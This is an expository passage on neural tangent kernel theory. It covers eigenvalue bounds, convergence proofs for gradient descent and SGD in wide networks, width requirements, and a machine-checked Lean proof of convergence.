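*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) bounds λ0 from above and below in terms of how well separated the inputs are. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, both layers trained, and unit inputs in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Inputs are δ-separated if every pair xᵢ, xₖ satisfies ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖ ≥ δ and ‖xᵢ + xₖ‖ ≥ δ. The second condition excludes nearly opposite inputs such as those in the hexagon. If the inputs are δ-separated and the network is wide enough, then with high probability λ0 is at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithms, and at most of order δ′, the distance between the closest two inputs. The bounds need no assumption about the distribution of the data, and the dimension can stay fixed while the number of examples grows.

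Many points on a low-dimensional sphere must crowd together. For n points drawn uniformly, Karhadkar and colleagues find that λ0 lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 points on a sphere in three dimensions, this is between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, both powers are above 0.9, so crowding has almost no effect. λ0 stays bounded away from zero exactly when the dimension grows at least in proportion to log n. But images are far from uniform on a sphere, and a photograph and a slightly cropped copy of it are close in any dimension.

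Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) study deep ReLU networks in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and have typical length √d. They also require any function of the input with bounded slope to stay close to its average, with tails like those of a normal distribution. This holds for normal data, for uniform data on a sphere or a cube, and for images that a generator with bounded slope produces from normal noise. They prove that if n grows no faster than a fixed power of d, then with probability approaching 1 as d grows, λ∞ is at least a constant times d and at most a constant times Ld, where L is the number of layers. The diagonal entries of this kernel are about Ld.

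In the infinite-width limit, adding layers can increase the kernel's smallest eigenvalue even when some inputs are close together. For ReLU networks with unit inputs, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that every off-diagonal entry of the kernel, divided by the number of layers, tends to ¼ as depth grows. The diagonal entries, divided the same way, are 1. For a fixed set of inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the divided matrix therefore tends to 1 − ¼ = ¾. For two inputs separated by an angle θ, this requires the number of layers to be well above π/θ, which is about 31 when θ is 0.1 radians.

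### From the infinite-width limit to a finite random network

A real network has a random kernel matrix K(w₀) instead of K∞. For the two-layer network with fixed output weights, it is an average over neurons:

K(w₀) = (1/m) Σⱼ Aⱼ.

The entry of Aⱼ for two inputs x and z is σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·z)(x·z). The matrices Aⱼ are independent, and each has expectation K∞, so their average approaches K∞ as the width m grows. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can change by no more than the spectral norm of the change in the matrix, so

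λ0 ≥ λ∞ − ‖K(w₀) − K∞‖.

It remains to bound the probability of a large deviation. Du and colleagues do this one entry at a time. For ReLU and unit inputs, each entry of K(w₀) is an average of m independent numbers that all lie in an interval of length at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, gives for all n² entries together

P(‖K(w₀) − K∞‖ ≥ λ∞/4) ≤ 2n² exp(−mλ∞²/(8n²)).

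The probability that the kernel matrix differs from its limit by λ∞/4 or more falls exponentially with the width. A width of order (n²/λ∞²) log(n/δ) is therefore enough for λ0 to be at least ¾λ∞ with probability 1 − δ.

Zhu's computer-checked proof treats the matrix as a whole, using a result called the matrix Bernstein inequality. His network trains both layers and starts with its neurons in k = m/2 identical pairs with opposite output weights. The two neurons in a pair contribute the same matrix, so K(w₀) is an average of k independent matrices, not m. Then, for every t > 0,

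P(‖K(w₀) − K∞‖ ≥ t) ≤ 4n exp(−t²/(2v + 2Rt/3)).

Here R is the most that a single pair can contribute to the deviation, and v measures the total variance of all the pairs. Both are proportional to 1/k, so the exponent grows in proportion to the width. (The factor is 4n instead of the textbook 2n because Zhu applies a one-sided bound twice.) Setting t = λ∞/2 shows that λ0 is at least half of λ∞, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the network widens.

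Non-degeneracy needs only half of this, since it does no harm if the eigenvalues come out too large. Karhadkar and colleagues show that for the first-layer part of a ReLU kernel a width of order (‖X‖²/λ∞) log(n/ε) keeps the smallest eigenvalue above a constant times λ∞ with probability 1 − ε. Here ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of inputs, and ‖X‖² is at most n for unit inputs. The requirement contains 1/λ∞ instead of 1/λ∞². With fixed output weights, a standard bound for sums of matrices without negative eigenvalues gives

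P(λ0 ≤ λ∞/2) ≤ n exp(−0.15 mλ∞/‖X‖²).

The two inputs at 0.1 radians show why a small λ∞ requires a wide network. Only about 3.2% of neurons are active on one input but not the other. A network of width 100 has about three such neurons, give or take two, so λ0 typically differs from λ∞ by about 50%. 4% of these networks have none, and their λ0 is only about 0.0025, while λ∞ is 0.018. A network of width 10,000 has about 318 such neurons, give or take 18, and λ0 is usually within about 5% of λ∞.

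In a deep network the neurons of one layer share all the weights below them, so K(w₀) is no longer an average of independent matrices. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that comparing it with K∞ entry by entry, using the available bounds, requires every layer to have a width of order n⁴. They instead bound the smallest eigenvalue of K(w₀) directly. The kernel is a sum of matrices, one for each layer's weights, and none of them has negative eigenvalues, so a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of one matrix is enough. They prove that one hidden layer with slightly more than n neurons suffices, wherever it is in the network, while the others can be much narrower.

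Bombari and colleagues reduce the number of neurons to about √n. Two neighbouring layers of 245 neurons have 60,025 weights between them, as many as parameter counting requires for a dataset of 60,000 images. They assume a smooth non-linear activation, the same kind of random data, and layers that widen with depth by at most a constant factor. If the number of weights between the last two hidden layers exceeds n by a factor of log⁸n, λ0 is at least a constant times that number in the conventional parameterisation. In their experiments with sigmoid networks whose width equalled the input dimension d, λ0 grew in proportion to d², as the theorem predicts. For 60,000 images, however, log⁸n is about 200 million, so the theorem explains how λ0 scales but gives no guarantee for any network of practical size.

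The most recent of these bounds makes the condition on the data easier to check. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study deep networks with smooth activations and no biases, and sharpen the probability guarantee of an earlier bound by Banerjee and co-workers. They assume only that the matrix with entries E[σ(w·xᵢ)σ(w·xⱼ)], which describes the first hidden layer at infinite width, is positive definite. For n inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, with n at most a power of d, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is above a fixed constant with high probability. The condition still fails for a tanh network if the data contain both an input and its negative.

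## Why a constant, non-degenerate kernel makes gradient descent converge

If the kernel matrix never changes and its smallest eigenvalue λ0 is positive, the loss falls to zero exponentially. In a real network the matrix does change, so a convergence proof must show that its smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number throughout training.

### When the kernel never changes

Let K be a fixed kernel matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. Under gradient flow the residual obeys dr/dt = −Kr, and the solution is

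r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0).

The matrix e^(−Kt) has the same eigenvectors as K, with e^(−λt) in place of each eigenvalue λ. If v₁, …, vₙ are perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, the loss at time t is

L(t) = ½ Σᵢ e^(−2λᵢt) (vᵢ·r(0))².

No term decays more slowly than e^(−2λmin t), where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue, so L(t) is at most e^(−2λmin t) L(0).

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size η. For a model that is linear in its parameters, the matrix J of output gradients is constant, and a step changes the outputs by exactly −ηJJᵀr. The residual after k + 1 steps is therefore

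r₍ₖ₊₁₎ = (I − ηK) r₍ₖ₎,

where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the part of the residual along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. That part shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue λmax gives the strictest limit, so gradient descent converges for every starting residual if and only if η < 2/λmax. For step sizes between 1/λmax and 2/λmax, the part along the top eigenvector changes sign at every step but still shrinks.

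The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, and the smallest one then limits the speed of convergence. At η = 1/λmax, the slowest part of the error is multiplied by 1 − λmin/λmax at each step. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the condition number, λmax/λmin.

The two-input ReLU example from the previous section illustrates this effect. The table lists the sum and difference of its two errors under gradient descent with step size 1.

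| Angle between inputs | Part of the error | Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Left after 10 steps | Steps to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | sum | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.0017% | 5 |
| 60 degrees | difference | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.7% | 12 |
| 0.1 radians | sum | 0.982 | 0.018 | almost nothing | 2 |
| 0.1 radians | difference | 0.018 | 0.982 | 83% | 249 |

A larger step size hardly helps the nearly parallel pair. Gradient descent diverges when the step size exceeds 2/0.982, or about 2.04, and at 2.5 the sum of the errors grows about 42-fold in ten steps. The best constant step size for any kernel matrix is 2/(λmin + λmax), which is 2 here because the two eigenvalues add up to 1. Even with that step size, 69% of the difference between the errors remains after ten steps.

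### The smallest eigenvalue gives a worst case

The λmin bound treats all of the error as if it lay in the slowest direction. Suppose the nearly parallel inputs have labels 1 and 0.8 and both outputs start at 0, so the loss starts at 0.82. The residual is −0.9 times (1, 1) plus −0.1 times (1, −1), so most of it lies in the fast direction. After ten steps of size 1, the loss is about 0.007, while the bound guarantees only that it is below 0.57.

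*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) uses this difference to prove a convergence theorem for wide networks. The standard bound gives a training time of order log(1/ε)/(ηλmin) to reach loss ε. The paper obtains a tighter bound from the correlation between the labels and the kernel, and checks it numerically on a convolutional network.

The exact solution also gives the distance the parameters travel. Integrating dw/dt = −Jᵀr(t) over all time gives a total change of −JᵀK⁻¹r(0), whose squared length is

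r(0)ᵀ K⁻¹ r(0).

The distance is therefore at most ‖r(0)‖/√λmin, with equality when the initial residual lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. For an initial residual of length 1, this bound is about 7.4 for the pair at 0.1 radians and 1.7 for the pair at 60 degrees. Small eigenvalues increase both the distance and the training time, which matters once the kernel can change during training.

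### The circular argument at finite width

A network of finite width has a moving kernel, but the residual equation dr/dt = −K(w(t))r still holds exactly. If the smallest eigenvalue of K(w(t)) stays above some positive number μ, then

d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀKr ≤ −2μ‖r‖²,

and the residual shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). The kernel may change as much as it likes, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above μ.

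The difficulty is to show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above μ during training. Bounding the kernel's change requires the parameters to stay near their starting point, which they do if the gradient shrinks fast enough for their total movement to be finite. But the argument that the gradient shrinks this fast already assumes that the smallest eigenvalue stays above μ.

Zhu describes the same loop and notes that informal proofs usually handle it by appealing to continuity. In the version submitted for review, the computer-checked theorem assumed the bound on the neurons' movement, but the published version derives it.

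### Breaking the circle

The proof starts from facts that do not involve training, and brings in training only at the end.

The kernel is non-degenerate at initialisation, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of K(w₀) is positive. The previous section examined this condition on the data, the architecture and the initialisation.

**It stays non-degenerate throughout a ball.** Suppose the model Hessian at every training input has norm at most C/√m within distance R of w₀. Let L_F be the Lipschitz constant of the outputs, meaning that a parameter change of length s changes the vector of all n training outputs by at most L_F·s. The spectral norm of J is then at most L_F, and the earlier bound on the kernel matrix becomes

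‖K(w) − K(w₀)‖ ≤ 2L_F √n · (C/√m) · R.

The smallest eigenvalue changes by no more than this norm, so if the right-hand side is at most λ0/2, every kernel matrix in the ball has smallest eigenvalue at least λ0/2. In their optimisation paper, Liu and colleagues call a model μ-uniformly conditioned on a region if its smallest kernel eigenvalue is at least μ everywhere in that region. Under this bound, the model is therefore μ-uniformly conditioned on the ball with μ = λ0/2.

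**The gradient cannot vanish before the loss does.** Since ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr, uniform conditioning implies

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ ½μ‖r‖² = μL(w)

at every point of the ball. This is the PL* condition. It is a variant of a condition that Polyak proposed in 1963 and that Łojasiewicz studied independently in a more general form. The original subtracts the minimum value of the loss on the right-hand side, so checking it at a point requires knowing that minimum. As Belkin points out, dropping the minimum makes the condition easy to check wherever the model can fit the data exactly. (The definition at the start of the paper by Liu and colleagues omits the factor ½, but their proofs use it, and so does Belkin.)

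If PL* holds in a region, the gradient there can be zero only where the loss is zero. Unlike convexity, PL* allows the solutions to form a curved set. For example, the toy model ux + v², with the single example x = 1 and label 1, has kernel 1 + 4v². This is never below 1, so PL* holds with μ = 1 over the whole (u, v) plane. The solutions form the parabola u + v² = 1, and the loss is non-convex near every one of them.

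**The loss decays and the path has finite length.** While the parameters remain in the ball, PL* gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μL, so the loss is at most e^(−2μt)L(0). The length of the path follows from comparing how fast the parameters move with how fast the residual shrinks. Because L = ½‖r‖²,

−d‖r‖/dt = ‖∇L‖²/‖r‖ ≥ √μ ‖∇L‖.

The inequality uses PL* in the form ‖∇L‖ ≥ √μ‖r‖. The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖, so each unit of distance lowers ‖r‖ by at least √μ. By time t, the length of the path is at most

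(‖r(0)‖ − ‖r(t)‖)/√μ.

**The path never leaves the ball.** Choose R = ‖r(0)‖/√μ, and suppose the path first reaches the edge of the ball at time T. Up to time T the path lies inside the ball, so the bound on its length applies. Under gradient flow the residual cannot reach zero in finite time, so ‖r(T)‖ is positive and the path is shorter than R. But any path from the centre to the edge has length at least R, so the path cannot reach the edge.

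Considering the first time the path exits the ball avoids circular reasoning, because the proof uses the kernel bound only up to that time, while the bound is known to hold. Since the path never leaves the ball, the loss decays exponentially for all time. The path also has finite length, so it converges to a point w* where the loss is zero, which proves that a solution exists without assuming it.

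The argument extends beyond neural networks. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, proves convergence for any non-negative function with continuous second derivatives, under a single condition that compares the function's starting value with the size of its gradient in a ball of radius R. For the squared loss, the condition becomes R > ‖r(0)‖/√μ. Chatterjee also shows that at time t the distance to the end point is at most Re^(−μt).

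### The width condition

The kernel bound and the path bound must hold for the same ball. The first requires

2L_F √n · CR/√m ≤ λ0/2, or m ≥ 16 n C² L_F² R²/λ0².

The second fixes the radius. With μ = λ0/2, we have R² = 2‖r(0)‖²/λ0. Substituting this gives

m ≥ 32 n C² L_F² ‖r(0)‖² / λ0³.

Any network that meets this condition converges to zero training loss under gradient flow, provided that C and L_F are valid bounds throughout the ball. In the NTK parameterisation, none of the quantities on the right grows with the width, because the starting outputs are of order 1, the gradients have bounded length, and λ0 approaches the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. A wide enough network therefore meets the condition. In deep networks, C also depends on logarithms of m and on the radius R, which doesn't depend on the width. Powers of log m grow more slowly than √m, so this changes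 the required width but not the conclusion.

For a two-layer tanh network with fixed output weights and a single training input of length 1, the constants are about C = 0.77, L_F = 1 and λ0 = 0.46. If the initial error is 1, the condition requires about 195 neurons. For 100 inputs of length 1, each with an initial error of 1, the only general bound on L_F² is 100. With this bound, the condition requires 19 billion neurons if λ0 is 0.1.

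The second number is so large partly because the argument combines several worst cases. The bound L_F² = 100 is reached only if all the gradients point the same way, and then λ0 would be zero. The Hessian bound also covers movement in the direction that changes the kernel most, which gradient descent generally does not take. Published width requirements depend on different powers of n and λ0, but they are also far larger than the widths of ordinary networks.

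If the smallest eigenvalue is allowed to fall by a fraction θ instead of one half, the number 32 becomes 4/(θ²(1 − θ)). Its smallest value is 27, at θ = 2/3, so choosing the best θ reduces the required width only slightly. Keeping 90% of the initial eigenvalue (θ = 0.1), and with it 90% of the guaranteed rate, requires a network about 14 times wider than θ = ½ does. As the width grows, the guaranteed rate approaches λ0, the rate for a fixed kernel.

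### Why the radius matters

A smallest eigenvalue that is positive at every point does not guarantee that gradient descent fits the data. The model f(w) = tanh(w) has one parameter, and its kernel on a single example is the squared slope of tanh, which is positive everywhere. But if the label is 2, no value of w fits the example, and gradient flow from w = 0 sends w to infinity.

The kernel in this model falls towards zero as w grows. Its smallest value within distance R of the start is 1/cosh⁴(R), so the path argument needs R ≥ |y| cosh²(R). Increasing R also increases the right-hand side, because a larger ball contains points with a smaller kernel, which allows a longer path. Some R satisfies the inequality only if |y| is at most about 0.448. For labels between 0.448 and 1 in size, gradient flow still reaches a solution, but this argument can't prove it.

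In a wide network, the Hessian is small enough that widening the ball barely lowers the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Chatterjee instead makes this eigenvalue large at initialization, in networks of any fixed width. The method requires smooth, strictly increasing activations and linearly independent training inputs, so the input dimension must be at least the number of examples. All biases and first-layer weights start at zero, the other hidden weights are positive, and the output weights are large. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue grows with the square of the output weights' size. If the activations are zero at zero, the network initially outputs zero for every input, so larger output weights don't increase the initial error. Increasing them therefore shrinks the radius ‖r(0)‖/√μ until the ball of that radius lies inside one on which the bound holds.

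Chatterjee tested this starting point on a small synthetic problem, using a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The average loss fell exponentially over 4,000 steps, by several orders of magnitude. With standard random initialisations at the same width, the loss did not consistently reach zero.

### The same argument neuron by neuron

Du and colleagues resolved this circularity for two-layer ReLU networks before the Hessian argument existed. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so they tracked how far each neuron's weights move instead of the whole parameter vector. They fixed the output weights and assumed inputs of length 1. Here λ∞ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix.

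The first step is to show that the kernel changes little if no neuron's weights move far. If a neuron's weights wⱼ move by at most R, the neuron can switch on or off at input x only if |wⱼ·x| was below R at the start. For normally distributed initial weights, this happens with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Each kernel entry depends on two inputs, so it changes by at most about 1.6R on average. Summing the changes over all n² entries shows that if R is of order δλ∞/n², the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ∞/2 with probability 1 − δ.

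The second step runs the other way. If the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above λ∞/2 up to time t, the squared residual has decayed at least as fast as e^(−λ∞t). A neuron moves at speed at most √n‖r‖/√m, because the network divides its output by √m. Integrating over time gives a total movement of at most

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ∞).

(The printed version lacks the factor 2, because it uses the decay rate of the squared residual for the residual itself. The slip affects only the constant in the width requirement.)

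Finally, if m is large enough for this distance to be less than R, a proof by contradiction shows that both statements hold at all times. The kernel therefore stays stable however long training lasts, whereas the theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers only a fixed training time.

Du and colleagues tested this explanation on 1,000 random points from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with labels drawn from a normal distribution. They ran 100 steps of gradient descent on networks of several widths. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and the maximum distance any neuron moved from its starting point was smaller.

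Zhu's computer-checked proof, which also follows individual neurons, adds a step that informal proofs usually skip by proving that gradient flow exists and is unique over any finite time. The final guarantee is

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ∞t/2),

where y is the vector of labels. The residual starts at −y because the neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel. With the kernel fixed at its infinite-width limit, the exponent would be −2λ∞t, so the guaranteed rate is four times slower. One factor of 2 allows for the random difference between the starting kernel and its limit, and the other for the kernel's movement during training.

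### Steps of finite size

A finite step can overshoot, so gradient descent needs a limit on the step size as well as on the radius. In their optimisation paper, Liu and colleagues assume that the outputs have Lipschitz constant L_F and that the change in J per unit of distance is at most β_F. They suppose that PL* holds with constant μ in a ball of radius

R = 2L_F ‖r(0)‖/μ

around w₀. Then the ball contains a solution, and gradient descent with any step size

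η ≤ 1/(L_F² + β_F‖r(0)‖)

converges to a solution in the ball, with loss after t steps of at most

(1 − ημ)^t L(w₀).

The curvature of the loss limits the step size. Its second-derivative matrix is JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ, whose norm is at most L_F² + β_F‖r‖. If η is at most one over this bound, a step lowers the loss by at least ½η‖∇L‖². By PL*, this decrease is at least ημL, so each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ.

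The curvature bound holds only where the residual is no larger than at the start, so we need to check that this condition holds throughout each step. Another first-exit argument shows that it does. Moving along the negative gradient lowers the loss at first, and while the loss remains below its value at the start of the step, the curvature bound prevents it from rising back to that value before the step ends.

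Liu and colleagues then add up the lengths of the steps. The step from w₍ᵢ₎ has length at most ηL_F‖r₍ᵢ₎‖, and these lengths shrink geometrically, so the sum is at most 2L_F‖r(0)‖/μ. Comparing each step with the drop in the residual, as in the continuous argument, gives a smaller total. With the same step size, the path has length at most

2‖r(0)‖/√μ,

which is only twice the bound for gradient flow. Since μ is never more than L_F², this radius is never larger than theirs. For the two inputs at 0.1 radians it is about seven times smaller. With this radius, the width condition for finite steps has the number 128 in place of 32, and is otherwise unchanged. With the larger radius, it would contain an extra factor L_F²/λ0.

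For a linear model, β_F is zero and L_F² equals λmax, so the theorem allows step sizes up to 1/λmax, half the true limit. At a step size of 1/λmax, the guaranteed factor for the loss is also somewhat pessimistic, at 1 − λmin/λmax instead of the exact (1 − λmin/λmax)².

For a wide network, β_F is at most √n·C/√m, so the extra term in the step-size limit goes to zero as the width grows. Du and colleagues need a different argument for ReLU, because a neuron may switch on or off in the middle of a step. They bound the contribution of the few neurons that could ever switch as an error, and the other neurons contribute exactly what a kernel step would. With a step size η of order λ∞/n², each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ∞/2.

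Plenk and colleagues give a similar argument for other losses that, as functions of the outputs, satisfy suitable smoothness and growth conditions. In their proof the parameters' speed decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the kernel's smallest eigenvalue multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss, so the parameters again stay within a fixed ball.

### Stochastic gradient descent

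In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The noise in these estimates usually prevents convergence unless the step size shrinks. But if the model can fit every example exactly, the noise disappears near a solution, because the gradient of each example's loss goes to zero there. Belkin cites the name "automatic variance reduction" for this effect.

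Liu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for random batches of s examples. Each example's loss must have curvature at most β, and PL* must hold with constant μ in a ball of radius

R = 2n√(2βL(w₀))/(μδ).

If the step size η is at most μ/(β(n²β + μ(s − 1))), then with probability at least 1 − δ the path stays in the ball and converges to a solution. The expected loss after t steps is at most

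(1 − μsη/n)^t L(w₀).

The factor 1/δ in the radius comes from Markov's inequality. The proof bounds the average length of the path, and the path is longer than 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. To cover 99% of runs, the ball's radius must be 100 times the average path length. The proof first assumes PL* everywhere and then considers only runs that stay in the ball, so the bound on the expected loss is best read as applying only to those runs.

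The guaranteed convergence is very slow. With 100 examples, β = 1, μ = 0.1 and batches of one example, the largest permitted step is 0.00001, and the bound needs about 100 million steps to reduce the loss by a factor of e (about 2.7). Full gradient descent with L_F² = 100 needs about 1,000 steps, each taking as much computation as 100 single-example steps. Small batches show no such disadvantage in real training. Belkin notes that the available bounds under PL* do not appear to be tight in the step size, while for convex problems the theory shows a large advantage for small batches.

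An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, extend Chatterjee's theorems to random batches by adding an assumption about the local structure of the loss. They prove convergence only with positive probability, which is weaker than the probability 1 − δ that Liu and colleagues obtain, but they give examples of finite-width networks that satisfy their assumptions.

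Some training methods deliberately add noise that does not vanish near a solution. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) studies such a method and uses the time of first exit to handle the risk that the parameters leave the ball. For deep networks, whose derivatives are not Lipschitz continuous, it uses a different exit time, chosen so that the kernel stays positive definite until then.

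### Training loss and new data

The theorems guarantee that the training loss goes to zero, which is impossible when a model can't fit all its data. For that case, Liu and colleagues relax PL* so that it needs to hold only where the loss is at least some ε > 0. Gradient descent then brings the loss below ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). They conjecture that many large models trained on large datasets stay where this relaxed condition holds until training stops, and so behave as if they had enough parameters to fit everything.

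These results do not cover accuracy on new data. The kernel matrix does not depend on the labels, which affect the convergence bounds only through the size of the initial residual. Suppose a network starts with all outputs at zero and trains on 10,000 images with labels +1 and −1. The initial residual has length 100 whether the labels are correct or come from coin tosses, so the required width and the guaranteed rate are the same, and the training loss goes to zero in both cases. But if the labels of new images are also coin tosses, no predictor can be right more than half the time on average.

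## How wide the network must be, and how fast it then converges

To apply a convergence theorem to a particular network, we need to know how wide the network must be. Published bounds on this width range from a power of log n to n⁶ and higher, where n is the number of training examples. Most also depend on λ∞, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix, and on δ, the probability that the random initial weights make the guarantee fail.

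### From the sixth power of n to its logarithm

In 2018 Li and Liang proved that gradient descent can bring the cross-entropy loss of a two-layer ReLU network close to zero. The width in their theorem grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the target loss, so it gives no finite network a guarantee of reaching zero. Du and colleagues removed ε later that year. For the squared loss, their theorem asks for a width of order

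n⁶/(λ∞⁴δ³).

The powers of n, λ∞ and δ in the width requirement come from the neuron-by-neuron proof, in which the bound on each neuron's movement, √n‖r(0)‖/(√m λ∞), must stay below a distance of order δλ∞/n². Solving for m gives a minimum width of order n⁵‖r(0)‖²/(λ∞⁴δ²). With probability 1 − δ, the squared starting error ‖r(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ, so a width of order n⁶/(λ∞⁴δ³) is enough.

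Four of the six powers of n in the width requirement come from one crude step. The proof bounds the change in the kernel matrix by adding up the absolute changes of all n² entries, as if every change lowered the smallest eigenvalue. Bringing the starting kernel close to its limit needs a width of order only n²/λ∞², up to a logarithm. For the 1,000 random points in Du and colleagues' experiment, λ∞ is about 0.25, so n²/λ∞² is 16 million, while n⁶/λ∞⁴ is about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and expected sharper ones to lower the requirement.

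Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks. The width they require is a polynomial in n, the number of layers L and 1/s, where s is the smallest distance between two inputs. They call the polynomial quite large but did not try to optimise it, and they attribute most of its size to worst-case estimates for the kinks of ReLU. The dependence on depth was harder to control. A concurrent proof by Du and co-workers, for smooth activations, gives a running time with a factor of 2^O(L) for fully connected networks. For 152 layers, the depth of a well-known image classifier, even 2^L is about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid the exponential by showing that gradients in a ReLU network neither explode nor vanish exponentially near a random start.

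For classification, the distance between two inputs matters only if their labels differ. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces s with φ, the smallest distance between inputs from different classes. If a dataset contains a photograph and a slightly cropped copy with the same label, s is tiny, but the distance between the two doesn't affect φ. As a dataset grows, s usually shrinks, while φ can stay fixed if there is a gap between the classes.

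The required width depends on the loss function. For cross-entropy, the width in Zou and colleagues' theorem also grows like 1/ε, so the theorem does not cover training all the way to zero loss. Classifying every training example correctly is easier, because ε never has to be smaller than (log 2)/n. A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss below (log 2)/n rules out mistakes.

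Two later results brought the requirement down much further. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that for smooth activations, the squared loss and well-spread inputs, about n² parameters are enough for a two-layer network, which means a width of about n²/d. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this is 4.6 million neurons. Ji and Telgarsky proved that for two-layer ReLU classifiers, a width that grows only as a power of log n is enough if the classes are separated by a margin γ. This condition means that some linear predictor on the gradient features of the infinitely wide network, with a weight vector of length 1, gives every training example the correct sign by at least γ. The required width also grows as a power of 1/γ.

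The margin condition excludes arbitrary labels. Averaging it over the training set shows that γ is at most √(yᵀK∞y)/n, where y is the vector of ±1 labels. If the labels are coin tosses, yᵀK∞y is n/2 on average for unit inputs, because every diagonal entry of the ReLU kernel is ½. The margin is then at most about 0.7/√n, so a power of 1/γ is again a power of n.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) predicts the whole training curve to within an error ε, but this more precise description requires a larger width than the result of Du and colleagues. The required width depends on κ, the standard deviation of the starting weights, which must be at most of order εδ/√n so that the network's outputs start near zero.

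| Theorem | Network | Loss | Width, up to constants | Layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | squared | n⁶/(λ∞⁴δ³) | first (training both adds a logarithm) |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep ReLU | squared and others | polynomial in n, L, 1/s | hidden |
| Zou and colleagues | deep ReLU | classification losses | polynomial in n, L, 1/φ; for cross-entropy also 1/ε | all but the output layer |
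| Arora and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | squared | n⁷/(λ∞⁴κ²δ⁴ε²) | first |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | two-layer, smooth | squared | n²/d | first |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | logistic | powers of log n and 1/γ | first |
| Zhu | two-layer, smooth | squared | n⁴/λ∞⁴ | both, with fixed biases |

It is hard to name the lowest known width requirement because the theorems make different assumptions. Bombari and colleagues derive a guarantee for gradient descent in deep networks whose number of parameters is within logarithmic factors of the minimum, n. Chatterjee's theorem holds at any fixed width, but only with at most as many examples as input dimensions and a specially chosen starting point.

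### The width in a machine-checked proof

Most of these theorems hide their constants. Zhu's theorem, which the proof-checking language Lean verified in 2026, spells them out.

The theorem assumes that λ∞ is positive for the training inputs. It also assumes neurons initialized in opposite pairs, frozen biases, the squared loss, bounded inputs and a bounded activation whose slope is bounded and changes at a limited rate. Tanh satisfies the conditions on the activation, as checked in Lean, but ReLU does not. The width must also satisfy two explicit lower bounds. One ensures that the kernel starts close to its limit (concentration), and the other keeps it from moving too far during training (drift).

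Lean then checks everything that follows from these assumptions: the starting kernel is non-degenerate with probability at least 1 − δ, the residual equation holds, the neurons stay near their starting points, and the residual decays. The concentration bound depends on a theorem of Lieb on matrix functions, which Zhu also had to prove because Lean's mathematical library lacked it. The whole development has about 76,600 lines.

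Zhu estimated λ∞ numerically, outside Lean, for ten random sets of inputs on a sphere. The table gives the widths at the smallest and the median of the ten estimates, for a tanh network, a failure probability of 1% and labels of typical size 1.

| | 16 inputs in 8 dimensions | 32 inputs in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| λ∞ | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
| Width for concentration | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
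| Width for drift | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The theorem requires more than 2 × 10¹⁶ trainable weights to fit 16 numbers. The drift condition is over ten million times stricter than the concentration condition, so it alone determines the required width.

Its size follows from a short calculation with the constants in the Lean files. For tanh and inputs of length 1, no neuron moves further than 12n/(λ∞√m). Such a movement changes a kernel entry by at most 14 times as much, and the norm of the matrix by at most n times the largest change in an entry. The total has to stay below λ∞/4, which means

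m > (672 n²/λ∞²)² ≈ 450,000 n⁴/λ∞⁴.

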